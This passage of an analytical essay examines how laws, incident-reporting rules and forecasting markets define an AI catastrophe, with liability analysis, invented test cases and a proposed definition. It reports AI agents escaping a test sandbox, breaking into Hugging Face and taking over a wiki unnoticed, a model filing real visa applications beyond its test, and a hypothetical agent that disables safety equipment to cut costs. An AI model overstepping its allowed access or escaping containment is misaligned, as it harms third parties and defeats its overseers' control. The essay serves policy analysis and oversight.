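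Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the gap at the hearing. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July incident would make them read like an indictment that included a confession. Much like the human-equivalent crime test, the substitution works for the agents' conduct, but it doesn't show that any actual employee had a guilty mind. Ohm thought the need to prove intent could limit the criminal law in some of these cases. He suggested strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury.

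Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it didn't know. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, another would be "at a minimum knowing". But under the Model Penal Code, knowing that something will happen requires practical certainty, and awareness that it might happen is closer to recklessness. A company that ran a million agents might be practically certain that one of them would break into something, but not that a particular test would lead to a particular break-in.

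### Was OpenAI reckless?

Before his hearing, Hawley sent a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which he called "reckless" both the test that led to the attack and the company's reported failure to take protective measures once it discovered the incident. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that the letter contained 16 questions, which Hawley wanted answered by 1 October.

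Altman declined to attend the hearing. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that OpenAI was working with both parties on safety legislation. Neither point addressed the charge of recklessness. OpenAI came closest to a defence in its technical report, where it called the models' actions "unintended". That answers an accusation of intent but not one of recklessness, since a company can be reckless about something it hoped would not happen.

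The dispute therefore depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. The best evidence for Hawley is that staff let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert had led them to misbehaving agents. Anyone who left those agents running while understanding that they might get out and attack a stranger consciously disregarded a risk.

OpenAI could reply that misbehaviour inside its own network didn't make an attack on another company obvious, and that the agents were supposed to be in an isolated environment. It could also argue that the test was justified, because someone has to measure how well models can hack before they are released. This would be a better defence of running the test than of leaving it unattended. What the staff on call that day knew may also not be enough to convict the company. Under the Model Penal Code, a corporation is usually guilty of a serious offence only if its board or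 a senior manager took part in it or recklessly tolerated it, and those staff may not have been senior enough.

Negligence would be easier to prove. A court would weigh the delay from pausing the run, probably a few days, against the danger that the alert had revealed, whether or not anyone had recognised that danger. On the public evidence, a court seems likely to find negligence and might find recklessness.

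Strict liability would avoid the argument about what the developer knew, but only if the rule covered models still in testing. The AI LEAD Act's strict rule applies to a product that was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and the model behind most of the attack had never been released. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers development and training as well as release, so a model's escape from a laboratory could count if it did enough damage.

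## Applying a definition to a case

In August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that a laboratory escape involving a break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been hurt, and no public estimate put the damage near $1 billion. It is less obvious whether the incident fell under the law's remaining category, which covers models that deceive their developer. Snow may well have been right, but his one-line answer doesn't show which test the incident failed.

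### Seven steps

Applying a definition in a fixed order makes the weak step easier to find. In this example, a variant of the earlier hospital case, a frontier model sets the drug doses, and an error in the model kills 120 patients over eight months.

1. *Fix the facts and the wording.* Write down what happened, when, and who was watching, with a source for each fact. Keep a copy of the definition as it stood at the time, because definitions change. New York rewrote its act within a year, and Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, called big ambiguities "shameful" for a market maker and promised to refine his criteria.
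2. *Count the loss.* Decide which deaths belong to the event, then make a low and a high estimate. If auditors think the error killed 120 patients but are sure of only 95, a threshold of 100 is still in doubt.
3. *Test causation*, using the definition's own test. The dosing model might be a material contribution to the deaths without being their main cause.
4. *Test the AI's conduct.* Describe what the system did before choosing a word for it. If the test depends on opinion, show people the description without the death toll, which would otherwise colour their answers.
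5. *Check for authorised instructions.* The order that matters is one for the harmful act itself. An instruction to "set the doses" doesn't authorise a tenfold overdose.
6. *Check the exclusions*, such as careless operators, public information or lawful federal activity.
7. *Record what remains uncertain.* Mark each step yes, no or open, and name the evidence that would change the mark.

One "no" usually ends the case, so it saves time to start with whichever step is cheapest to check.

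Several answers of "probably yes" can combine to make "probably no" overall. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each of four steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. Civil courts generally avoid this calculation by considering each element of a claim separately, so a claimant who proves all four elements to 80% wins. A question that resolves on "the balance of evidence" could use either method, and its author should choose one before anyone bets.

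### Who decides

The first person to apply a statute is usually an employee of the company that built the model. Under SB 53, the developer judges whether it has had a critical safety incident and reports one only if it decides that it has. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, but must first learn of the incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

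*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this arrangement. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives the government the job of checking their claims. That check is weak if the government learns about an incident only when the company decides it qualifies.

A court can order a company to hand over its logs and order its engineers to testify under oath. But courts are slow, and they hear only cases that someone is entitled to bring. New York's amended act gives victims no right to sue over violations, while the Future of Life Institute's model bill would let them sue.

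Forecasters have no such powers. On Manifold, a question's author normally decides whether an event counts, mostly from news reports. The market on 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 leaves borderline cases to a "good-faith judgment by the creator/mods", meaning the author or Manifold's moderators. Oleg Eterevsky's Manifold question, which covers $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths, has a separate answer for each year. When a reader objected that one disputed event could cancel the whole question, he replied that he would cancel only a particular year.

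Another proposal is a *resolution council*, a standing panel that would give its best subjective judgement when no public source settles a question. It was meant for quantities such as the share of working hours that people will spend overseeing AI. It would also suit McDuck's test of what "most smart people would say", since a panel of nine can vote on whether a decision was reckless. But its members would rely on the same news reports as everyone else, so the council would be better at settling disagreements about words than at finding missing facts.

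### Reports that could supply the facts

Incident reports are the obvious source of those facts. The main American and European duties differ in what sets off a report and how soon it is due:

| Duty | What sets it off | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
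| RAISE Act as amended, New York | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough for a reasonable belief, that one has occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
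| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

Under the EU Act, a "serious incident" includes a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI may cause the harm indirectly. The first death caused by the dosing model would therefore meet the EU definition. All 120 deaths together might not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, because a dosing error isn't clearly a "loss of control" and isn't on the list of acts that make a risk catastrophic.

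In California, a developer has to report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the company was using the model internally. Adding to the report later is optional. Reports are exempt from public records requests in both California and New York, so forecasters will see only anonymised, aggregated summaries. These are due each year, from 1 January 2027 in California and 1 January 2028 in New York. A summary that lists "three incidents, two involving internal use" won't have enough detail to resolve many forecasting questions.

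Most of the incidents in the news fell outside these duties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That claim seems too broad, since the exemption in the text on AGORA covers only tests designed to provoke deception.

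Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He was probably right if he meant the bill's separate reporting category for models that act on their own in ways that raise the risk of a critical harm. The break-in itself was far too small to be a critical harm.

OpenAI notified the European authorities about Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It also used the European reporting system after its agents took over a German wiki for two months. But a reporting deadline doesn't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. No monitoring system caught the takeover, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

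The federal government began asking for incident reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed real visa applications. Unable to load a practice form, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for disclosure.

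Another gap is that SB 53 encourages reports about less powerful models but doesn't require them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a similar worm shut down the hospitals, no frontier developer would have anything to report.

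### How databases record intent

Some forecasting questions rely on public databases instead. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, about incidents that cost over $100 million in 2026, lists official incident databases among its sources.

The AI Incident Database collects cases, largely from news reports. Its basic entry lists the alleged developer, deployer and victims, but not what anyone intended. Outside groups record intent in separate classifications. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology first sorted incidents into accidents, harms that were "deliberate or expected", and unclear cases. Its later scheme records whether the system was *designed* to do harm and, if so, whether it did the harm its designers intended.

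The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks described in research papers and reports, not events. It labels each risk by cause (a human, an AI or something else), timing and intent. A risk is "intentional" if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

These labels aren't interchangeable. If terrorists used a chatbot to make a pathogen, Georgetown's later scheme would classify the chatbot as a system not designed to do harm, while MIT's would classify the case as intentional harm by humans. Someone searching the Georgetown labels for deliberate attacks could miss this case.

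The reliability of the labels is also unclear. Two Georgetown annotators classify each incident independently before a review, so their agreement can be measured. The MIT team relied mainly on one expert to code its entries, so there is no second set of labels to compare. Neither group seems to have published an agreement rate for intent.

The raw rate at which coders agree could be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If 80% of incidents are accidents and 20% are deliberate, two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time. Coders who agreed on 85% of cases would have covered only about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53). Intent is probably among the harder fields to code, because news reports seldom include evidence of it.

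### Five cases under six definitions

The five invented cases below all involve a frontier model. Nobody supervises it closely except where noted, and any serious injury is fatal.

- *Trading.* A bank's agent misreads a price feed and loses $3 billion of the bank's money in an hour. It stays within its permissions, and other traders gain most of what the bank loses.
- *Hospital.* The dosing model's error kills 120 patients over eight months. The hospitals don't notice the pattern.
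- *Pathogen.* A terrorist group gets past a model's safeguards. The model corrects the group's mistakes with advice that isn't publicly available, and the pathogen kills 400 people.
- *Cost-cutting.* A factory manager tells an agent to cut costs. It switches off a system that it has identified as safety equipment, and 60 workers die. The damage to the factory is well under $1 billion.
- *Army.* An officer with the authority to do so picks a target. The army's AI hits exactly that target, and 150 civilians die. The strike is lawful.

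Each cell gives the result and the point that decides it. "Open" means that the text supports more than one answer.

| Definition | Trading | Hospital | Pathogen | Cost-cutting | Army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrooge McDuck, 100 deaths | No: nobody died | Probably yes: one source, and at least "poor judgement" | Open: was the AI the main cause? | No: under 100 deaths | No: authorised order |
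| Metaculus, lower question | Open: is a trading loss "economic damage"? | Open: did careless monitoring cause it? | No: people sought the disaster | No: under 100 deaths | No: a human ordered it |
| SB 1047 | No: not a crime | Open: was it gross negligence? | Yes: biological weapon | Open: are 60 deaths "mass casualties"? | Probably no: not a crime if lawful |
| SB 53 | No: not a listed act | No: not a listed act | Yes: expert-level assistance | Open: was it murder, or evading control? | No: not a listed act |
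| SB 3444 | No: not a crime | Open: was it criminal negligence? | Yes: biological weapon | No: under 100 casualties | Probably no: not a crime if lawful |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Open: is it "damage to property"? | Yes: 100 deaths within 12 months | Open: did the model "cause" it? | No, taken alone | Open: did the model "cause" it? Orders are no exception |

A third of the cells are open. Only four are a clear yes, and three of those concern the pathogen. (SB 53 defines a risk, so its "yes" also assumes that the danger was foreseeable and material beforehand.)

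The trading agent causes the largest financial loss, but none of the six definitions clearly covers it. A small change in its conduct could affect that result more than another billion dollars in losses. If the agent had placed fake orders to move the price, which might be a crime if a human trader did it, the case could satisfy SB 1047 and SB 3444.

The Future of Life Institute's bill covers the hospital deaths whether or not anyone was at fault, but only because the hospitals used a general-purpose model. The bill excludes models built and used for "a single, well-defined task" in a constrained setting, so it might not cover the same deaths if a purpose-built dosing program caused them.

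The cost-cutting agent is the closest of the five cases to what AI safety researchers worry about, since it knowingly removed a protection to reach its goal, but it doesn't clearly meet any of the definitions either. With 40 more deaths, it would probably meet McDuck's and SB 3444's, and it would meet Metaculus's if the manager hadn't been careless. It still might not meet SB 53's, because the doubt there is about conduct rather than the number of deaths.

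The Institute's twelve-month total for each developer could make the deaths of the 60 factory workers part of a catastrophe that also includes the hospital deaths, even though the two incidents were separate. This would happen if the same company had built both models and enough of the deaths fell within the same year.

### Where definitions fail in use

McDuck's criteria on Manifold depend on "a consensus" and don't cover lasting disagreement. Suppose 70% of experts blame the AI for a disaster in 2034, 30% blame its operators, and neither group changes its mind. The question would probably resolve No, the same result as if nobody had died. The bombing of the school in Minab could produce this kind of disagreement, since officials have given conflicting accounts of AI's role in it.

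More evidence could settle some disputes, but the developer often holds it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker on whether OpenAI was reckless.

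Evidence can also disappear. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports but don't specify what evidence a developer must keep or what investigation should follow. Illinois does require an annual independent audit. GovAI recommends that lawmakers list the data developers must preserve, extend reporting to near misses and to models still in training or testing, and require independent investigations of the worst cases. It also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Preserving data seems the most urgent, because investigators can fill the gaps in a thin report later only if the logs still exist.

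Human carelessness can exclude a disaster from the count, for example if a hospital keeps using the dosing model after a warning. Metaculus's exclusion for human negligence tends to rule out slow disasters, because the longer a fault lasts, the more likely it is that somebody should have noticed it.

*What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* is an early discussion of what looks like a draft of Metaculus's lower question. The draft covered any event "precipitated by AI". A commenter brought up MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. MCAS probably wasn't AI, but a similar system might include some. The commenter wanted the question to separate an AI that proves untrustworthy from one that performs reasonably well inside a badly designed system. The final title on Metaculus requires an "AI malfunction", which helps separate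 the two.

People also have reasons to argue for one classification over another. A hospital might blame the model to protect its staff, while the developer blames the hospital. Under the Institute's bill, a hospital would owe nothing, so its lawyers would have little reason to dispute that the model was at fault. Under SB 3444, a developer could even have a reason to argue that a disaster was *large* enough to be a critical harm, because the bill's protection from liability starts there. An army may prefer to blame an analyst so that it can keep using its software, whereas the analyst's commander may find it easier to blame the software. On a betting site, the people arguing in the comments have often bet on the answer.

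### A model definition

The following wording, meant for a forecasting question, tries to avoid the worst of these problems:

An AI catastrophe is more than 50 deaths within twelve months that would not have happened without the same improper act by an AI system, whether done once or repeated. An act is improper if a competent and careful person with the same information would not have done it. An act does not count if someone entitled to order it did so, unless the order was plainly unlawful. An event can still count if other people were careless or committed crimes. A panel named in advance decides on the balance of probabilities and publishes its reasons. It may draw unfavourable conclusions if a company withholds records. If the panel cannot decide within two years, the question is cancelled.

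The threshold of more than 50 deaths uses the same number as SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, so forecasts and official assessments would concern harms of roughly the same size. The definition leaves out injuries and monetary damage because they are harder to count, but a companion question could cover them.

*Within twelve months* allows enough time to count the harm from a pandemic or a hospital error that does damage slowly. The limit is arbitrary, but without one the definition would eventually include almost any widely used system with a persistent fault.

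The words *would not have happened without* limit the count to deaths that the AI's act added, which were nine million of the twelve million in the earlier example of the AI-designed pathogen. The panel should compare the event with a world in which no AI did the act, so that the availability of the same help from a rival's model is not an excuse.

The phrase *the same improper act, or repeated act* means that unrelated accidents count separately, while instances of the same mistake by thousands of copies of a model count together. An act includes a failure to act.

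*A competent and careful person* avoids having to decide whether a machine can be malicious. It also sets a higher bar than "poor judgement".

The definition excludes acts ordered by *someone entitled to order that act*, so the lawful strike on a chosen target doesn't count. The factory deaths do, because the manager ordered savings, not the removal of safety equipment. A massacre also counts, even if a head of government commands it, because the exclusion doesn't cover plainly unlawful orders.

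Developers are most likely to object to the clause *carelessness or crime by other people*. A terrorist attack can count as AI-caused under this clause if a model gave help that a careful expert would have refused. That is acceptable in a forecasting question, where nobody pays damages, but a liability law would need a separate rule for dividing the blame.

The last paragraph replaces "consensus" with named people, a standard of proof and a deadline. The panel can't force a company to produce its logs, but the rule on withheld records gives the company some reason to cooperate. The panel should use that rule sparingly, because a company may have honest reasons for secrecy, such as an unpatched security flaw.

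Under this wording, the hospital, pathogen and cost-cutting cases would probably count, and the trading and army cases would not. The hospital case is the least certain of the three because the panel would have to decide whether a careful doctor with the model's information could have made the same mistake, and the evidence might be in training records that only the developer has.

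## Reading probabilities given under different definitions

Manifold traders have priced two questions about an AI killing at least a million people before 2040, one at 25% and the other at 10%. The 25% question covers any AI act that shows poor judgement, while the 10% question excludes risks that operators knew about and deaths for which people merely used AI as a tool. This difference in definitions explains some of the gap, but so might the date of each price or who bet. Starting with identically worded questions helps separate these causes.

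### The 2040 ladder

In April 2025, Scrooge McDuck's eight questions on Manifold had the prices in the second column below.

| Deaths, at least | Price | Chance, given the row above | Price if AI disasters thinned out like wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.77 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.60 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 0.81 | 0.15% |
| 1 million | 25% | 0.86 | 0.015% |
| 10 million | 18% | 0.72 | 0.0015% |
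| 100 million | 16% | 0.89 | 0.00015% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 0.44 | 0.000015% |

The third column shows each price divided by the one above it. Any disaster that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 100, so 60 divided by 78 is the chance of a 1,000-death disaster by 2040, given that a 100-death disaster happens by then. The seven ratios have a geometric mean of about 0.71, so raising the death threshold tenfold lowers the probability by about 29% on average.

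Subtracting the prices for two neighbouring death-toll thresholds gives the chance that the worst disaster falls between them. For example, traders gave a 24% chance that it kills at least 1,000 people but fewer than 10,000. They also gave a 22% chance that no disaster kills 100 or more people.

### How heavy the tail is

McDuck expected AI deaths to follow a power law, in which the chance of at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−*k*. Every tenfold increase in *x* therefore multiplies the chance by 10^−*k*. A factor of 0.71 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.15.

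That figure is slightly too low because the chance of at least one disaster can't exceed 100%, which pushes the probabilities on the bottom rungs closer together. The expected *number* of disasters has no such limit. If disasters occur independently, a 78% chance of at least one corresponds to about 1.5 expected disasters, and a 7% chance to 0.073. The expected number is then multiplied by about 0.65 at each rung, and *k* is about 0.19.

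Published exponents for human violence are much higher. They usually describe the frequency of events of exactly size *x*, so they need 1 subtracted before they can be compared with the ladder. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* gives an exponent of about 2 for wars, which makes *k* about 1, although some estimates for wars between states are nearer 0.5. For terrorist attacks with at least ten deaths, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports 2.4 ± 0.2, based on 13,274 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2008, which makes *k* about 1.4. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* derives 2.5 for attacks within a war and finds it consistent with data from Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia.

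Each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event ten times rarer if *k* is 1 and 25 times rarer if *k* is 1.4. The last column of the table starts from the same 78% and applies the slope for wars. This gives a disaster that kills a billion people a chance of about one in seven million, while traders gave it 7%.

When *k* is below 1, the largest events account for most of the expected deaths. Even if every disaster on the ladder killed only the minimum for its rung, and only the worst one counted, the prices would imply about 79 million expected deaths by 2040, 70 million of them from the top rung. Preventing every disaster that kills fewer than 100 million people would hardly change the total, and a long quiet period would be weak evidence about the average.

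A power law also implies, according to *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), that large wars may simply be "scaled up" versions of small ones. If AI disasters were like that, better handling of small accidents might also prevent large ones. But forecasts with a flat slope could instead come from a belief that there are two kinds of AI disaster. Suppose there is a 15% chance that AI gets out of control and kills at least 100 million people, and that other disasters become rarer with size at the rate wars do. This fits the 16% price at 100 million deaths quite well, but it implies about 26% for 1,000 deaths and 16% for 10,000, well below the prices of 60% and 36%. Traders who really believed the prices at these lower thresholds must have expected ordinary accidents to have a heavy tail too.

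The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a rough check from people who were not betting on Manifold. In May and June 2026, the institute's panel of AI experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by then. The two death thresholds are a little over seven tenfold steps apart, which makes *k* about 0.23 on the corrected basis. The two questions differ in more than size, but the experts' probabilities fall with severity nearly as slowly as the traders' do, so the ladder's flat slope probably isn't just an accident of a small market.

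### A check that anyone can make

A higher death threshold can never be more likely to be reached than a lower one. The 2040 prices follow this rule, but prices in McDuck's 2029 series did not in early 2025, when traders gave a 56% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of 1,000.

A Yes on 1,000 deaths cost 55 and a No on 10,000 deaths cost 44, so buying both for 99 guaranteed a profit. At least one would pay 100 whatever happened, and both would pay if the worst disaster killed at least 1,000 people but fewer than 10,000. In a busy market somebody would have made this trade, but most of the markets in the series had fewer than 15 traders. The profit could also be as little as 1% after nearly four years, and in such a small market the purchases themselves would have moved the prices. The two prices were inconsistent by only one point, but the gap between the same thresholds is 24 points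 in the 2040 markets, so at least one of the two prices was probably off by much more than a point.

Questions with different deadlines allow a similar check. One Manifold market on a rogue AI that kills a million people splits the possible dates into bands. In February 2026, the bands up to 2040 added up to 15%, and those up to 2045 added up to 22%. Separate Manifold markets with the same criteria stood at 10% for 2040 and 24% for 2045. The probability assigned to the years between 2040 and 2045 is therefore 14 points in the separate markets and 7 in the banded one, though the prices may not come from the same month. The banded market also implies a 78% chance by 2100, with 31 points of it after 2075. It had only eight traders, who probably had no specific theory about risk that late in the century.

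### What subtraction gives

Metaculus has two questions on AI malfunction before 2032, with different severity thresholds. The lower threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the higher is 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. In January 2025, the forecast for the lower threshold was 80%, based on 136 forecasters, and half of their estimates were between 67% and 85%. The forecast for the higher threshold was 25% early that year.

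Subtracting the higher-threshold question's probability from the lower one's gives 55%, the chance that the lower question resolves Yes and the higher one No. A post comparing Manifold and Metaculus questions gives this figure but describes it as the chance of a disaster with 100 to 1,000 deaths *or* $1 billion to $200 billion of damage. That is slightly wrong, because a disaster stays below the higher threshold only if it causes fewer than 1,000 deaths *and* less than $200 billion of damage. An accident that killed 300 people and did $300 billion of damage would fit the post's description because of its death toll, but it would also resolve the higher question Yes.

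The description also leaves out futures with more than one disaster. If a medium-sized accident happened in 2027 and an enormous one in 2030, both questions would resolve Yes, and the 55% would not include that future. The chance of at least one medium-sized disaster is therefore between 55% and 80%.

By November 2025 the lower-threshold question was still at 80%, with 141 forecasters, but the higher-threshold question had risen to 40%, with 41 forecasters. The difference had shrunk to 40 percentage points, and the chance of reaching the higher threshold if the lower one is reached had risen from 31% to 50%. Neither question has a track record yet. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) posed a narrower question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, about AI cyberattacks before 2025. Forecasters gave it 1%, and it resolved No, as almost anyone would have predicted.

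### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

For the largest disasters, Metaculus asks separately how likely a catastrophe is and how likely AI is to be its main cause. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the main cause if that happened. Multiplying the two gives a 13.2% chance of a fall that large caused mainly by AI.

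The multiplication is right, but the inputs are very uncertain. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 14% to 52% for any catastrophe and from 15% to 75% for AI's role. Multiplying the low ends gives 2%, and multiplying the high ends gives 39%. By March 2025, the figure for AI's role in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) was 30%, which lowers the product to about 10%. If the first catastrophe settles the question, the product excludes an AI catastrophe that follows another kind, such as a nuclear war.

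On another question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), forecasters gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will kill at least 95% of humanity. A power law with the ladder's slope would give a higher chance, around 70%, because 95% is less than one tenfold step above 10%. So this forecast is, if anything, less all-or-nothing than the ladder.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used the same threshold. It included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 experts, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.4%. Ezra Karger, who led the study, reported in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters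 and experts think about existential risks* that experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause and superforecasters gave 1%.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard with more recent estimates for a catastrophe of this size. Each estimate is the median forecast of four AI models.

| Who made the forecast | When | AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 |
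|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | 2% |
| Metaculus, product of two questions | Early 2025 | 10% to 13% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 5% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | 12.3% |

These definitions are nearly the same, yet the highest estimate is about six times the lowest. The experts' estimate fell from 12% to 5%, but the panels had different members, so the fall doesn't show a trend. Estimates also depend on assumptions about AI progress. When the institute told its 2026 panel to assume slow progress up to 2030, the median expert gave 2% by 2100. When told to assume rapid progress, the median expert gave 10%.

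The widest disagreement appeared in a follow-up to the tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and rewording the threshold would not close that gap.

### The same size with different rules on conduct

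Definitions should still matter, since a rule that excludes wars or crimes makes a Yes harder to reach. These Manifold questions differ in what they exclude:

| Harm and deadline | What counts | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths before 2040 | Poor judgement by the AI; not authorised orders | 60%, April 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | AI a primary cause; weapons, misuse and self-driving fleets count | 73%, February 2026 |
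| 1 million deaths before 2040 | Poor judgement by the AI; not authorised orders | 25%, April 2025 |
| 1 million deaths before 2040 | Rogue AI; no known risks, no use as a tool | 10% or 15%, depending on the market |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion before 2030 | Misuse and armed conflict count | 32%, early 2025 |

At the 1,000-death threshold, the broader question covers four fewer years than McDuck's but has a higher price. Weapons are the most likely reason. One trader on Manifold bought Yes and linked to a report on AI weapons in Ukraine, commenting that such weapons seemed likely to kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. The question's creator didn't expect many deaths from self-driving cars. But the market had only six traders, and its price is ten months newer than McDuck's.

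At the threshold of a million deaths, the rogue-AI price is 10 to 15 points below McDuck's. The rogue-AI rule also adds up deaths from different systems within a year, which should raise its price. If traders had the rules in mind, the rule's exclusions must therefore lower the price by more than the gap. But two markets with identical rules differ by 5 points, so it seems safe to say that the exclusions matter, but not to estimate by how much.

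The question at 32% had a higher probability than McDuck's question on 100,000 deaths before 2029, even though its threshold of a million deaths is ten times as high. The post that compared them suggested this may be because the 32% question counts misuse and financial damage. That question also runs for a year longer. The two probabilities alone can't show how much each of these three differences contributed to the gap.

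Forecasts of biological risk give some idea of how large the excluded share might be. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about epidemics that people cause, with or without AI's help. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over fifteen years, those rates compound to 4% and 20%. AI accounts for the extra 16 points, but mostly through people using it, so McDuck's wording might exclude much of that risk. His figure for 100,000 deaths was 29%. If these experts are right, this one kind of misuse is more than half as likely as everything he counts.

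A cleaner test would be to ask the same people the same question twice, once with the clause on human orders and once without it. Any difference between their answers would be due to the clause.

### Panels on smaller harms

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put an identically worded question to three groups, so little differed except the people answering. Experts gave a 62% chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

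Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035 and, it appears, a one in four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying by the 62% chance that it happens gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Metaculus forecasters gave 80% for roughly the same period as the 16%. The expert panel used a lower threshold for deaths and had human misuse in mind as well as malfunctions, both of which should make its figure higher. Only the damage threshold should make the Metaculus figure higher, since it is $1 billion and the panel's is $100 billion. If the two groups agreed about the future, at least 64 of the 80 percentage points would have to come from accidents that do billions of dollars of damage and kill fewer than 50 people. That is possible for software failures, but it is more likely that the groups disagree.

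Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report some of the highest figures from any panel. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, in which the experts saw each other's reasons and could revise their ratings. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a comparable intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming nobody took extra precautions, the experts gave a mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 of 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. The mean was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the two highest means fell to 12%.

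Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament's forecasts for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Including intangible harms probably raised their own figures further, because experts could count a loss of privacy or of shared facts that killed nobody. They also reported means, which one very high answer can raise substantially. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 60%, the median is 3% but the mean is about 15%.

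They also warn against adding the 24 risks together, because one disaster can belong to several categories. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) had the same problem with its estimates by cause. One note on the group's list expresses doubt about whether a war started by AI belongs under AI or war.

### Few traders, long waits and no payout

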